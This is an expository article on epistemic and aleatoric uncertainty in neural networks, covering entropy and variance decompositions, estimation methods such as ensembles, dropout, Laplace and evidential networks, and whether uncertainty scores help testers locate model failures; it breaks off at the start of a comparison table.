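# Epistemic uncertainty in deep learning and whether it can locate the failures of large models

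## What is epistemic uncertainty, and why would a tester want to measure it?

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the right prediction that comes from a model's lack of knowledge, and more training data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the outcome itself for a given input, so more data of the same kind does not reduce it. In deep learning, the model is a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable weights. Training sets those weights so that the network's outputs fit a set of examples.

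The distinction appeals to people who test large networks because they cannot try every input before release. Knowing where epistemic uncertainty is high would at least suggest where to start, and testers hope it would also show where the network fails. That hope depends on several assumptions, which are easier to separate once the quantities are defined exactly.

### The coin and the dictionary

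Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by comparing whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails with whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may find the two answers equally likely in both cases, but they can look up the word in a dictionary and have no comparable way to find out how the coin will land.

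Engineers who analyse risk made this distinction before machine learning researchers did. Hüllermeier and Waegeman cite a 1996 paper by Hora and a 2009 article by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen in *Structural Safety*, titled *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?* The distinction matters when further investigation is possible. Soil samples can reduce uncertainty about a foundation, but not about how severe next winter's worst storm will be. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, took the distinction from the 2009 article and applied it to networks that label every pixel of a street scene or estimate each pixel's distance from the camera. In their example images, aleatoric uncertainty is high along the edges of objects and for things far from the camera. Things that were rare in the training images, such as people in one of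 the indoor scenes, have high epistemic uncertainty.

The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how the problem is set up. If a doctor has one measurement per patient, the values for sick and healthy patients may overlap, and the resulting uncertainty counts as aleatoric. Adding a second measurement may separate the groups, showing that the apparent chance was due to missing information. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) therefore call the division a modelling convention in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, and some critics doubt that current estimates separate the two kinds at all.

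Lack of knowledge also has more than one source. A trained network may fall short of the best network of its kind because it saw too little data, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman call the resulting doubt approximation uncertainty. The best network of that kind may also fall short of the truth, and they call this doubt model uncertainty. They argue that model uncertainty nearly vanishes for deep networks, which are flexible enough to fit almost anything, but they assume that later inputs come from the same source as the training data. They add that if the source can change without warning, even assessing the uncertainty becomes difficult or impossible. Testers often care about inputs from a changed source. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) uses a wider definition of epistemic uncertainty that covers biased and incomplete training data as well as scarce data, which is closer to what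 a tester has in mind but harder to quantify.

Someone who must act at once on a single prediction may need only the total uncertainty. Separating the two kinds is useful to people who can postpone the decision or gather more information. In active learning, for example, a developer chooses which unlabelled examples to pay annotators for, and Gillis and Trappenberg point out that choosing by total uncertainty wastes money on hopelessly noisy examples. A tester also chooses what to examine next, but is looking for examples the model gets wrong rather than examples that would teach it something. These may be different examples, because a model can be quite unsure and still right.

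### From one set of probabilities to many

For each input, a classifier assigns probabilities to the possible outputs, which together are called its predictive distribution. A photograph might get 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". These probabilities show how uncertain the classifier is, but not what kind of uncertainty it has. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin whose bias could be anything, and the predictive distribution is 50/50 for both.

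Telling the coins apart requires a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over predictive distributions. For the fair coin, it puts all its probability on 50/50, while for the mystery coin it spreads from "always tails" to "always heads". Similarly, a weather forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50 percent, and very unsure about an estimate of 20 percent that rests on little data.

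In a neural network the second-order distribution usually comes from the weights. Many different settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and the posterior, written $p(w \mid D)$, is the distribution over weights $w$ that remains plausible after seeing the training data $D$. Each setting gives its own predictive distribution $p(y \mid x, w)$ for the output $y$ given the input $x$. Averaging over all of them gives

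$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw .$$

Averaging is good for making predictions, but it hides how much the individual networks disagree, which is what matters here. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network of realistic size, so researchers often use a deep ensemble instead, which is a set of networks, called members, trained separately on the same task. They interpret disagreement among the members as epistemic uncertainty.

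### Splitting the total

For outputs that are categories, the usual yardstick is entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y),$$

which is 0 when one outcome has all the probability and 1 bit for a fair coin. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, showed how to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in Bayesian networks, and their split of the entropy has become standard:

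$$\underbrace{H[p(y \mid x, D)]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\, H[p(y \mid x, w)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; w \mid x, D)}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

If the weights are fixed at one setting, there is no uncertainty about them, so any entropy left in the network's prediction must be aleatoric. Subtracting the average of this remaining entropy over the plausible settings from the total entropy gives the mutual information $I$ between the output and the weights, which measures how much one would learn about the right weights by seeing the true output. For an ensemble, $I$ is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when all members give the same probabilities.

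For outputs that are numbers, variance takes the place of entropy. If member $m$ of an ensemble with $M$ members predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means, then

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[y \mid x]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

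Suppose two networks estimate the distance to a parked car. One predicts a mean of 10 metres and the other 14, each with a variance of 1. Each mean lies 2 metres from the midpoint, so the variance of the means is 4. Adding the average variance of 1 gives a total variance of 5, of which 4 is epistemic.

### Two members, two classes

The smallest ensemble that can disagree has two members, and two classes are enough to show what the entropy split does.

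| Members' probabilities for class A | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 and 0.99, true class is B | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

When both members give 50/50, their average is also 50/50, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the difference is zero and all the uncertainty is aleatoric.

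When one member gives 99/1 and the other 1/99, the average is again 50/50 and the total is 1 bit. But each member's prediction has an entropy of only $0.99 \times \log_2(1/0.99) + 0.01 \times \log_2(1/0.01)$, or about 0.08 bits. Subtracting this from the total leaves 0.92 bits of epistemic uncertainty. The uncertainty is also mostly epistemic under the variance formula. With the classes coded as 0 and 1, the total variance is 0.25, and 0.24 of it is variance of the means.

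In the bottom row, both members give 99/1 in favour of the wrong class. Total uncertainty is 0.08 bits and epistemic uncertainty is zero, yet the prediction is wrong. The calculation is correct, because the formula measures disagreement among plausible networks and these two agree. Networks can easily agree on a wrong answer. For example, if annotators had labelled every wolf in the training photographs as a husky, each new member would learn the same mistake, and more data from the same annotators would reinforce it.

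Classifiers do make confident mistakes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two test photographs that EfficientNet, an image classifier, got wrong. It gave "typewriter keyboard" a probability of 83.14 percent for one and "stone wall" 87.63 percent for the other. Because the example involves only one network, it doesn't show whether other members of an ensemble would have disagreed. How often they would has to be measured, and the answer determines how many confident mistakes their disagreement could reveal.

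The members in the table that agree on 50/50 will pick the wrong class about half the time, and their epistemic uncertainty is zero as well. A ranking by epistemic uncertainty therefore puts both the noisy input and the confident error at the bottom. Epistemic uncertainty also doesn't grow in any simple way with ignorance. For the mystery coin, where every bias is equally plausible, the expected entropy is 0.72 bits, which leaves only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Two nearly certain members that contradict each other give a value more than three times as high.

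### What counts as a failure

Being wrong is easy to define for a classifier with an answer key. It is less obvious for a system that paints pictures or writes summaries. Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024), in *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, give a definition that covers both. Let $m$ be a function that scores outputs, $y_{\text{human}}$ the output that people specify, $y$ the model's output, and $C$ the conditions of the trial. The model fails under $C$ if the discrepancy $\Delta$ between the two scores exceeds a margin $\epsilon$:

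$$\Delta\big(m(y_{\text{human}}),\, m(y) \mid C\big) > \epsilon .$$

A failure is an output that falls short of a stated human standard by more than a stated margin. If the standard is a quality score of 8 out of 10 and the margin is 2, a picture that scores 5 is a failure and one that scores 7 is not. The result depends on which standard is chosen, because the same picture can meet a standard for sharpness and fail one for social bias.

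A single bad output is rarely much use to an engineer, who can do more with a failure region, a describable set of inputs on which the model fails unusually often. Sagar and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion v1-4, a text-to-image diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image through many small denoising steps. They built prompts from three personal attributes, three professions and three places, and identified the combination of a "distinct" "artist" in a "research center" as a failure region. An engineer could, for instance, use that description to collect better pictures of such scenes and train the model on them.

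An uncertainty signal might help a tester with two tasks. Failure detection means judging whether the model's output for a given input is wrong, where the inputs come from users or a test set. Failure search means choosing which inputs to try in order to find failure regions. The tester has to come up with these inputs, and has a limited budget for running the model under test (the model whose failures the tester wants to find) and for paying people to judge the outputs.

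### Scoring the signal

The common measure for detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success. If a model produces two failures, with scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three successes, with scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of a failure and a success. The failure at 0.9 outranks all three successes and the failure at 0.4 outranks two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

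When failures are rare, a detector with a high AUROC can still give a tester many false alarms, because AUROC does not depend on how common failures are. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are failures, a threshold that catches 80 percent of the failures and flags 10 percent of the successes leaves the tester with 80 real failures and 990 false alarms to read through.

Calibration is a separate property. A model is well calibrated if about 80 percent of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 are right, and likewise for other probabilities. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 80 right, and another 100 with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 60 right, the gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the expected calibration error is 0.05.

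Good calibration doesn't show that a model can flag its own mistakes. A model that assigns 0.7 to every answer and gets 70 percent of them right has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5, because its scores give no reason to suspect one answer more than another. Conversely, halving every uncertainty score ruins calibration without changing the AUROC. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that adjusting a trained model's probabilities improves calibration on familiar data but doesn't make the model robust on unfamiliar data, where it can still be confidently wrong.

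### The tester's argument

Sagar and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty is high in areas where knowledge is lacking, and that those are the areas to explore for failures. They make this case for uncertainty-guided testing in two sentences before turning to a different method. The full argument has four steps.

1. Models err unusually often where they lack knowledge.
2. The epistemic uncertainty that researchers compute is high where a model lacks knowledge.
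3. So the computed uncertainty is high where the model fails.
4. So a tester who looks where it is high will find more failures than one who spends the same effort some other way.

Each step needs its own kind of evidence, and results for one often circulate as if they supported another.

We can test whether models err where they lack knowledge without using an uncertainty score, by varying the training data and measuring the errors. Kendall and Gal trained a network to estimate depth on a quarter, a half and all of Make3D, a set of photographs with laser-scanned distances. The root mean square error fell from 5.76 to 4.62 to 3.87. So lack of knowledge does cause errors, but this result falls well short of showing that it causes most of them, especially in models trained on enormous amounts of data. Kendall and Gal themselves hold that large datasets remove most epistemic uncertainty. Some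 failures also seem to come from learning the data too faithfully. On the prompts that Sagar and colleagues singled out, Stable Diffusion produced 1.65 images of men for each image of a woman. If the training images also skew toward men, this imbalance doesn't come from a gap in the model's knowledge that a tester could find.

An experimenter can check whether the computed number tracks lack of knowledge by withholding training data, or by feeding the network out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those in its training data. Kendall and Gal did both. As the Make3D training set grew from a quarter to the whole, epistemic variance on Make3D test images fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. On indoor scenes, which the fully trained network had never seen, epistemic variance rose to 4.87. Both results match the theory. However, 4.87 on unfamiliar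 scenes is lower than the 7.73 on familiar scenes from the network trained on a quarter of the data, so epistemic variance can be used to rank inputs for one network but does not compare well across networks.

Kendall and Gal's conclusion that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data fits their depth network better than their network for labelling street scenes. On indoor images, the labelling network's epistemic variance rose about ninefold, but its aleatoric measure also more than doubled, from 0.11 to 0.26.

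Many published AUROC figures measure how well a score separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, but a model does not necessarily fail on an unfamiliar input. Sagar and colleagues object that it is often unclear what counts as unfamiliar, such as whether a photograph with altered contrast does. They say they want to know where failures occur, whether or not the inputs are unfamiliar.

Testing the claim that uncertainty is high where the model fails requires comparing uncertainty scores directly with errors, using AUROC or a similar metric. Kendall and Gal discarded pixels in order of uncertainty and found that the remaining predictions became steadily more accurate. Accuracy rose in much the same way whether the network estimated only aleatoric or only epistemic uncertainty. These results are decent evidence that uncertainty of some kind goes with error, but they give little reason to do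 the extra work of estimating the epistemic part, at least on images that resemble the training set.

Testing the last step requires comparing an uncertainty-guided search with random sampling or a rival method, on the same model and with the same budget, and counting the failures each finds. A score that does well at detection may still do poorly in this comparison, because the highest scores may all point to one failure region that the tester already knows about, or to inputs that no user will ever send. Sagar and colleagues give the example of a vision system that fails equally in rain and snow, for cars that will drive in a tropical city. Computing the score must also take less work than running the model and checking its outputs, and they judge that measuring epistemic uncertainty for models such as Stable Diffusion is "not pragmatic".

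The tester also lacks knowledge, and this is easy to confuse with the model's lack of knowledge. Sagar and colleagues map a model's behaviour by marking regions where it fails, regions where it works and regions their search never visited, and they use "epistemic" for the confidence that grows with repeated visits. This is the tester's uncertainty about the model under test. A tester can quantify it by training a surrogate, a small model that predicts where the model under test fails. The surrogate's epistemic uncertainty is high wherever the tester has tried few inputs, including regions where the large model was trained on a million examples and performs well.

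## How is epistemic uncertainty estimated in a neural network?

Both measures of epistemic uncertainty, the mutual information and the variance of the means, compare the predictions of several plausible networks. Bayes' rule defines how plausible each network is after training on the data $D$:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{\int p(D \mid w')\, p(w')\, dw'} .$$

The prior $p(w)$ is the probability of a setting of the weights before any training, and it is usually higher for small weights. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the correct answers in the training set. Multiplying the two is easy for one network, but the denominator adds up this product over every possible network. ResNet-50, an image classifier often used for comparisons, has about 25 million weights. Trying only two values for each weight would mean evaluating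 $2^{25{,}000{,}000}$ networks. No formula gives the sum directly, because a network's output depends on its weights in a complicated, nonlinear way.

Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids computing the denominator. It moves through the space of weights step by step, using only the ratio of two numerators to visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. With enough steps, the visited networks are true samples from the posterior, but this takes many steps, and each requires a lot of computation. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a 2021 study in which Izmailov and colleagues used the whole training set at every step to get a reference posterior. Approximations that take less computation often differed from it substantially. Most practical methods nevertheless use such an approximation, and some don't estimate the posterior at all.

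### Variational networks

A variational network replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(w)$, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight. Training therefore sets two numbers per weight, a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The aim is to bring $q$ as close as possible to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Nobody can compute that divergence without knowing the posterior, but minimising it is equivalent to minimising

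$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[-\log p(D \mid w)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big] .$$

The first term is small when networks drawn from $q$ fit the data, and the second is small when $q$ stays near the prior. The second term keeps the standard deviations from shrinking to zero. Each training step draws a network by setting $w_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is standard Gaussian noise, and adjusts the means and standard deviations by ordinary gradient descent. A weight that strongly affects the fit ends up with a small $\sigma_i$, while a weight that doesn't affect the fit keeps the prior's wide spread.

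At test time the user draws perhaps 20 sets of weights, runs the input through each and measures how much the outputs disagree. This disagreement comes entirely from the weights' learned standard deviations.

The fitted Gaussian is usually too narrow. Suppose a network has a single weight and fits the data equally well at $w = -1$ and $w = +1$, but badly in between. A Gaussian wide enough to cover both values would put much of its probability on weights near zero, where the fit is poor, and this form of the divergence penalises that heavily. Training therefore produces a narrow Gaussian around one of the two values. Real networks have many such separate solutions, called modes. A 2020 analysis by Fort and colleagues, cited by Gillis and Trappenberg, found that common variational methods capture only one. The method also doubles the number of trainable parameters.

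### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each step, so that no unit depends too heavily on particular others. Users normally turn it off after training. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on and running each input through the network many times. They showed that this amounts to variational inference with an unusual $q$, in which each unit's outgoing weights are either all at their trained values or all zero.

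A network that already has dropout layers needs no change to its training. For a numerical output, *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) treats the passes at test time like ensemble members and splits the variance of their predictions in the same way. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) used a typical setting of 20 passes and a dropout rate of 0.2 for image classifiers.

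The disagreement comes from the random switching, so it doesn't necessarily shrink as data accumulates, as epistemic uncertainty is supposed to. Consider a single weight $w$ with input $x$. At a rate of 0.2, dropout multiplies $x$ by 0 with probability 0.2 and by 1/0.8 otherwise, which keeps the average at $x$. The output $wx$ then has a variance of $0.25\,w^2x^2$, so more training data can reduce the variance only by changing $w$. This can happen in practice, since the epistemic variance of Kendall and Gal's depth network, which used dropout, fell as the training set grew. But the user also chooses the dropout rate, and a different rate gives a different amount of uncertainty for the same data.

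Networks that differ only in which units are off are also very similar to each other. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that dropout tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, especially far from the training data, though it remains popular because it is easy to use.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of $M$ networks trained without approximating the posterior. Each network starts from different random weights and usually receives the examples in a different order. At test time, the user runs the input through every network and applies the entropy or variance split to the $M$ resulting predictions.

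Training pushes an ensemble's members towards the same answers on the training examples but not elsewhere, so their different starting points can lead to different answers on unfamiliar inputs. Fort and colleagues found that independently trained members end up in separate modes, with high-loss barriers between them. Five networks from different modes can disagree more, and more usefully, than a hundred variations on one network. Gillis and Trappenberg say that ensembles commonly use five members ($M = 5$) and that adding more helps little.

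There is no rule for how much the members of an ensemble should disagree. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, point out that the amount of disagreement depends on choices such as the learning rate, the batch size and the penalty on large weights, which developers make for other reasons. Some experts recommend giving each member a different random resample of the training set, which increases disagreement, and others recommend giving every member the full set. Two ensembles that are about equally accurate can therefore assign different amounts of epistemic uncertainty to the same input.

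Their remedy rescales the two kinds of uncertainty separately. One constant makes every member more or less confident, and a second increases or decreases how far the members' scores lie from their average score. Suppose two members give class A scores of 1 and 3 relative to class B. The network converts these scores to probabilities of 0.73 and 0.95, which average 0.84. Doubling the disagreement changes the scores to 0 and 4 and lowers the average probability to 0.74. If both members had given a score of 2, doubling the disagreement would have changed nothing.

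Heiss and colleagues choose the two constants that make the resulting probabilities best fit a validation set. On text classification tasks, an ensemble of 5 adjusted this way could outperform ensembles of up to 50 with a standard one-constant adjustment. The method takes little compute, but it cannot help with a mistake that all members share, because there is no disagreement to scale.

Training several networks takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for ways to build an ensemble with less. BatchEnsemble gives all members one shared weight matrix $W$ and multiplies it, entry by entry, by a matrix built from two short vectors per member, $W_m = W \odot (r_m s_m^\top)$. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each member adds only 2,000 numbers to the million shared ones. But according to Gillis and Trappenberg, Zamyatin and colleagues showed in 2026 that the members'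 predictions are nearly identical. Snapshot ensembles save several versions of one network during a single training run, and SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights from near the end of a run. Both usually stay within one mode. So far, these methods have reduced computation mostly by giving up the diversity that makes ensembles useful.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that somebody has already trained. Near the trained weights $\hat w$ the training loss is roughly a bowl, and the curvature matrix $H$, which contains the second derivatives of the loss, describes how steep the bowl is in each direction. Where the sides are steep, a small change to the weights spoils the fit, so the data determine the weights precisely. Where the bowl is flat, many other settings fit almost as well. Treating the bowl as exactly quadratic turns the posterior into a Gaussian,

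$$p(w \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}\big(\hat w,\ (H + \lambda I)^{-1}\big),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the damping $\lambda$ comes from the prior. It keeps the variance finite in directions where the loss is flat.

To get from the weights to a prediction, the user computes the sensitivity $g(x)$, the change in the output for input $x$ per unit change in each weight. If the output changes roughly linearly with the weights, its epistemic variance is

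$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] \approx g(x)^\top (H + \lambda I)^{-1} g(x) .$$

For example, if a network has a single weight, with curvature 99 and damping 1, the variance of that weight is $1/(99+1) = 0.01$. An input with sensitivity 2 then has a predictive variance of $2^2 \times 0.01 = 0.04$. For an input with sensitivity 10, the same uncertainty about the weight gives a predictive variance of $10^2 \times 0.01 = 1$, which is 25 times as large.

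These numbers could come from the model $y = wx$ with a noise variance of 1 and 99 training examples, all at $x = 1$. The sensitivity is then $x$, so the uncertainty grows with distance from zero. With 999 examples, the weight's variance would be 0.001 and both predictive variances would fall by a factor of ten, as epistemic uncertainty should. With no examples, the curvature would be 0, the weight's variance would be 1, and the predictive variances would be 4 and 100.

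*Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (Nodet and George, 2026) derives a similar formula without a posterior. The formula estimates how much a prediction would vary if the noise in the training labels were different. For one weight and a noise variance of 1, the weight's variance is $H/(H+\lambda)^2$. In the example this is 0.0099, so the predictive variances are 0.0396 and 0.99, almost the same as before.

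With no examples, the Laplace formula gives a variance of 1 and the paper's formula gives 0, because the damping holds the weight at zero whatever the labels are. A tester looking for gaps in the training data would want the Laplace result in this extreme case. The paper's estimator can still be useful when data is scarce but not absent. On California house prices, for example, it singled out districts far from the training data.

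The Laplace approximation is hard to compute for large networks because $H$ has one row and one column per weight. For ResNet-50's 25 million weights, the full matrix has about 600 trillion entries, or 2.5 petabytes at four bytes each. Users therefore simplify $H$ in one of three ways.

- A diagonal approximation keeps one number per weight and ignores how changes in different weights could compensate for each other.
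- A Kronecker-factored approximation treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs.
- A last-layer approximation treats every weight before the final layer as certain.

Users often combine these approximations. ResNet-50's last layer connects 2,048 features (the numbers the earlier layers compute from the image) to 1,000 classes, so it has about 2 million weights. Their full curvature matrix would still take up 17 terabytes, but the two Kronecker factors have $2{,}048^2 + 1{,}000^2$ entries and take up only 21 megabytes. *Evidential Transformation Network* used Kronecker factors on the last layer for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but used a diagonal matrix for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, for lack of computing resources.

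The approximation describes only one mode. The last-layer version also cannot represent doubt about the features. If the earlier layers turn a photograph of an unfamiliar animal into the features of a typical cat, the photograph gets the same uncertainty as a typical cat. Even so, Kristiadi and colleagues found in 2020 that a minimal Bayesian treatment of the last layer reduces overconfidence.

Assessments of the last-layer version's calibration differ only mildly. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) calls it competitive with that of deep ensembles, with negligible extra computation, citing Daxberger and colleagues, who did much to revive the method. Gillis and Trappenberg rate its calibration as medium. They rate its detection of out-of-distribution inputs as low, near or below what an ordinary network's own confidence achieves. That low rating is to be expected, since the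 method treats the network's features as fixed.

### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs a second-order distribution directly, so one network and one forward pass are enough. For a classifier with $K$ classes, this is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ per class. The predicted probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k / \sum_j \alpha_j$, and the sum of the parameters represents the amount of evidence. The software library and benchmark *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) measures epistemic uncertainty as vacuity, $K / \sum_j \alpha_j$.

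With two classes, parameters of 1 and 1 describe a coin whose bias could be anything, and parameters of 50 and 50 describe a coin that is almost certainly close to fair. Both pairs give a 50/50 prediction, but the vacuity is 1 for the first and 0.02 for the second. For numerical outputs, the network predicts four parameters of a different distribution, from which the user computes both kinds of uncertainty.

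This method does not measure disagreement between networks, so it has to learn the amount of evidence during training. But the training data give only a label for each example, not the correct second-order distribution. If the loss depends only on the predicted probabilities, an output of 1 and 1 scores exactly as well as 50 and 50, because both give each class a probability of one half. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* cites a 2022 proof that models with different epistemic uncertainty can reach identical training losses.

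Hofman and colleagues use a loss that does depend on the evidence, the squared error averaged over the Dirichlet distribution, but this doesn't solve the problem. For an input whose labels are half A and half B, the loss is 0.67 with parameters of 1 and 1, and 0.505 with 50 and 50. More evidence always gives a lower loss, whether the training set contains ten such examples or ten million. Keeping the evidence from growing requires a regulariser, an added penalty on unwarranted evidence, whose strength then largely determines the reported uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues set that strength to 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet.

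Two variants try to supply the missing information. Prior networks train on a second set of out-of-distribution inputs, for which the evidence should be low, and they work to the extent that these inputs resemble the unfamiliar ones that turn up later. Posterior networks learn a density for each class over the features $z$ and set

$$\alpha_k = 1 + N_k\, p(z \mid k),$$

where $N_k$ is the number of training examples in class $k$. With 5,000 examples and a density of 0.01 the parameter is 51. Far from all the training features the density is close to zero, every parameter is close to 1, and the network's output is again that of the mystery coin.

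### Distance in feature space

Other single-pass methods measure how far an input lies from the training data. A simple example, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), trains an ordinary classifier, runs the training set through it once more and fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. At test time, DDU treats low density under these Gaussians as epistemic uncertainty and the entropy of the classifier's probabilities as aleatoric uncertainty. An older method, DUQ, uses the distance to the nearest class centre.

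Distance-based methods work only if unfamiliar inputs get features far from those of the training data. Classifiers tend to discard whatever doesn't help to separate the training classes, so a new object can get nearly the same features as a familiar one. Many of these methods therefore use spectral normalisation, which limits how much any layer can stretch distances, so that distances between features roughly match distances between inputs. SNGP uses spectral normalisation and also replaces the usual output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance grows with distance from the training features. In the setup of Hofman and colleagues, SNGP computes the features once and then draws 100 samples from the output layer, which takes far less time than 100 passes through the network.

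Gillis and Trappenberg rate DDU and its relatives as comparable to deep ensembles at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. They also cite Postels and colleagues, who warned in 2022 that the reliability of such estimates depends on the network's architecture and training. A network may also fail on an input that lies among its training examples, which gives testers another reason for caution.

### Learning from observed errors

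Instead of inferring errors from disagreement or distance, one can train a second model to predict them. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2023) call this direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, in *DEUP*. Their definition of epistemic uncertainty is the part of the expected loss that a perfect predictor would avoid. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, use the same quantity and call it regret:

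$$\text{regret}(x) = \text{expected loss of the model at } x \;-\; \text{expected loss of the best possible predictor at } x .$$

Suppose 90 percent of annotators label a blurry photograph "cat" and 10 percent "dog", and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6. With the logarithmic loss in bits, the model's expected loss is 0.80. A predictor that gave "cat" a probability of 0.9 would have an expected loss of 0.47, which is the lowest possible because the annotators disagree. The difference, 0.33 bits, is the model's regret. For a Bayesian model, Paplhám and colleagues show that mutual information equals the regret the model expects under its own posterior. If the posterior is wrong, the actual regret can be far from the expected regret.

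Lahlou and colleagues run the trained model on examples it has not trained on and record the loss for each. They then train a second model to predict that loss from the input. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they subtract an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, which is zero if the task has no noise, from the predicted loss. At test time, the second model does not need access to the first model's weights.

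This method can find confident mistakes that every member of an ensemble shares. If all the members label wolves as huskies, their loss on correctly labelled photographs of wolves is high, and the second model can learn this from a few examples. But the labels must come from better annotators than the original ones, or the recorded loss will be low.

The second model learns from errors that have already been observed, so it may predict poorly for other kinds of input. Lahlou and colleagues reduce this problem by giving it extra information about each input, such as the density of training data around it and the variance from an ensemble or a similar method. The method also needs a good estimate of the noise to subtract. Without one, it returns the total expected loss, which is still useful for spotting errors but is no longer epistemic uncertainty. The second model closely resembles the tester's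 surrogate in purpose and design.

### Which methods work best on ordinary classifiers?

For several years the standard reference was a 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, which measured each method's accuracy and calibration on increasingly corrupted test images. Deep ensembles deteriorated least, and dropout generally did worse. Gillis and Trappenberg later reported that the lead of ensembles narrows once their members are well calibrated, and that much of it comes from using $M$ times as much training compute.

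In newer comparisons, the ranking depends on the task. Hofman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet and tested them first on selective prediction, in which the classifier abstains on the inputs with the highest uncertainty. The score is the average accuracy on the remaining inputs as the share of inputs it abstains on rises from zero to nearly all. This task is close to failure detection, since a good score requires the errors to be among the most uncertain inputs.

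A single ordinary network was highly competitive. The methods that beat it represented uncertainty in different ways, and Hofman and colleagues attribute those methods' success mainly to how the underlying ensemble was built. The evidential network and the posterior network did consistently worse than the single network. A user who only wants to catch errors on familiar kinds of images therefore gains little from most of these methods.

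The results changed when Hofman and colleagues tested how well the classifiers could tell ImageNet photographs from pictures of textures and from iNaturalist wildlife photographs. Deep ensembles clearly outperformed the single network, as did a variant that stops training each member at a different point. The evidential and posterior networks were again among the worst. Gillis and Trappenberg rate this family as medium to high on the same kind of task, but they base the rating on the paper that introduced posterior networks. The result from Hofman and colleagues deserves more weight because they had no stake in that method.

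In active learning, the third task, epistemic uncertainty did badly. On two tabular datasets, no method beat an ordinary network that requested labels for the inputs whose two most probable classes were closest in probability, and most failed to beat one that requested labels at random. On CIFAR-10 the ensembles did clearly better, but mostly because ensembles predict better to begin with. Total uncertainty worked at least as well as epistemic uncertainty throughout. Hofman and colleagues suggest this is because noisy inputs cluster around the boundaries between classes, where a new label is informative.

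Simple problems may show little difference between the methods. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) examined whether second-order distributions have what it calls epistemic calibration, and none of the Bayesian or ensemble methods did poorly on a simple dataset.

All of these tasks measure epistemic uncertainty indirectly. Paplhám and colleagues tested uncertainty scores against regret, which requires knowing the loss of the best possible predictor. They estimated that loss from datasets in which many people labelled each image, such as CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 photographs. They ranked fourteen methods, including all the main families except error prediction, by how well their scores identified regret, and then ranked them again by their performance on each of the usual tasks. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are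 unrelated.

| Ranking by regret compared with ranking by | CIFAR-10H | APPA-REAL (ages of faces) |
|---|---|---|
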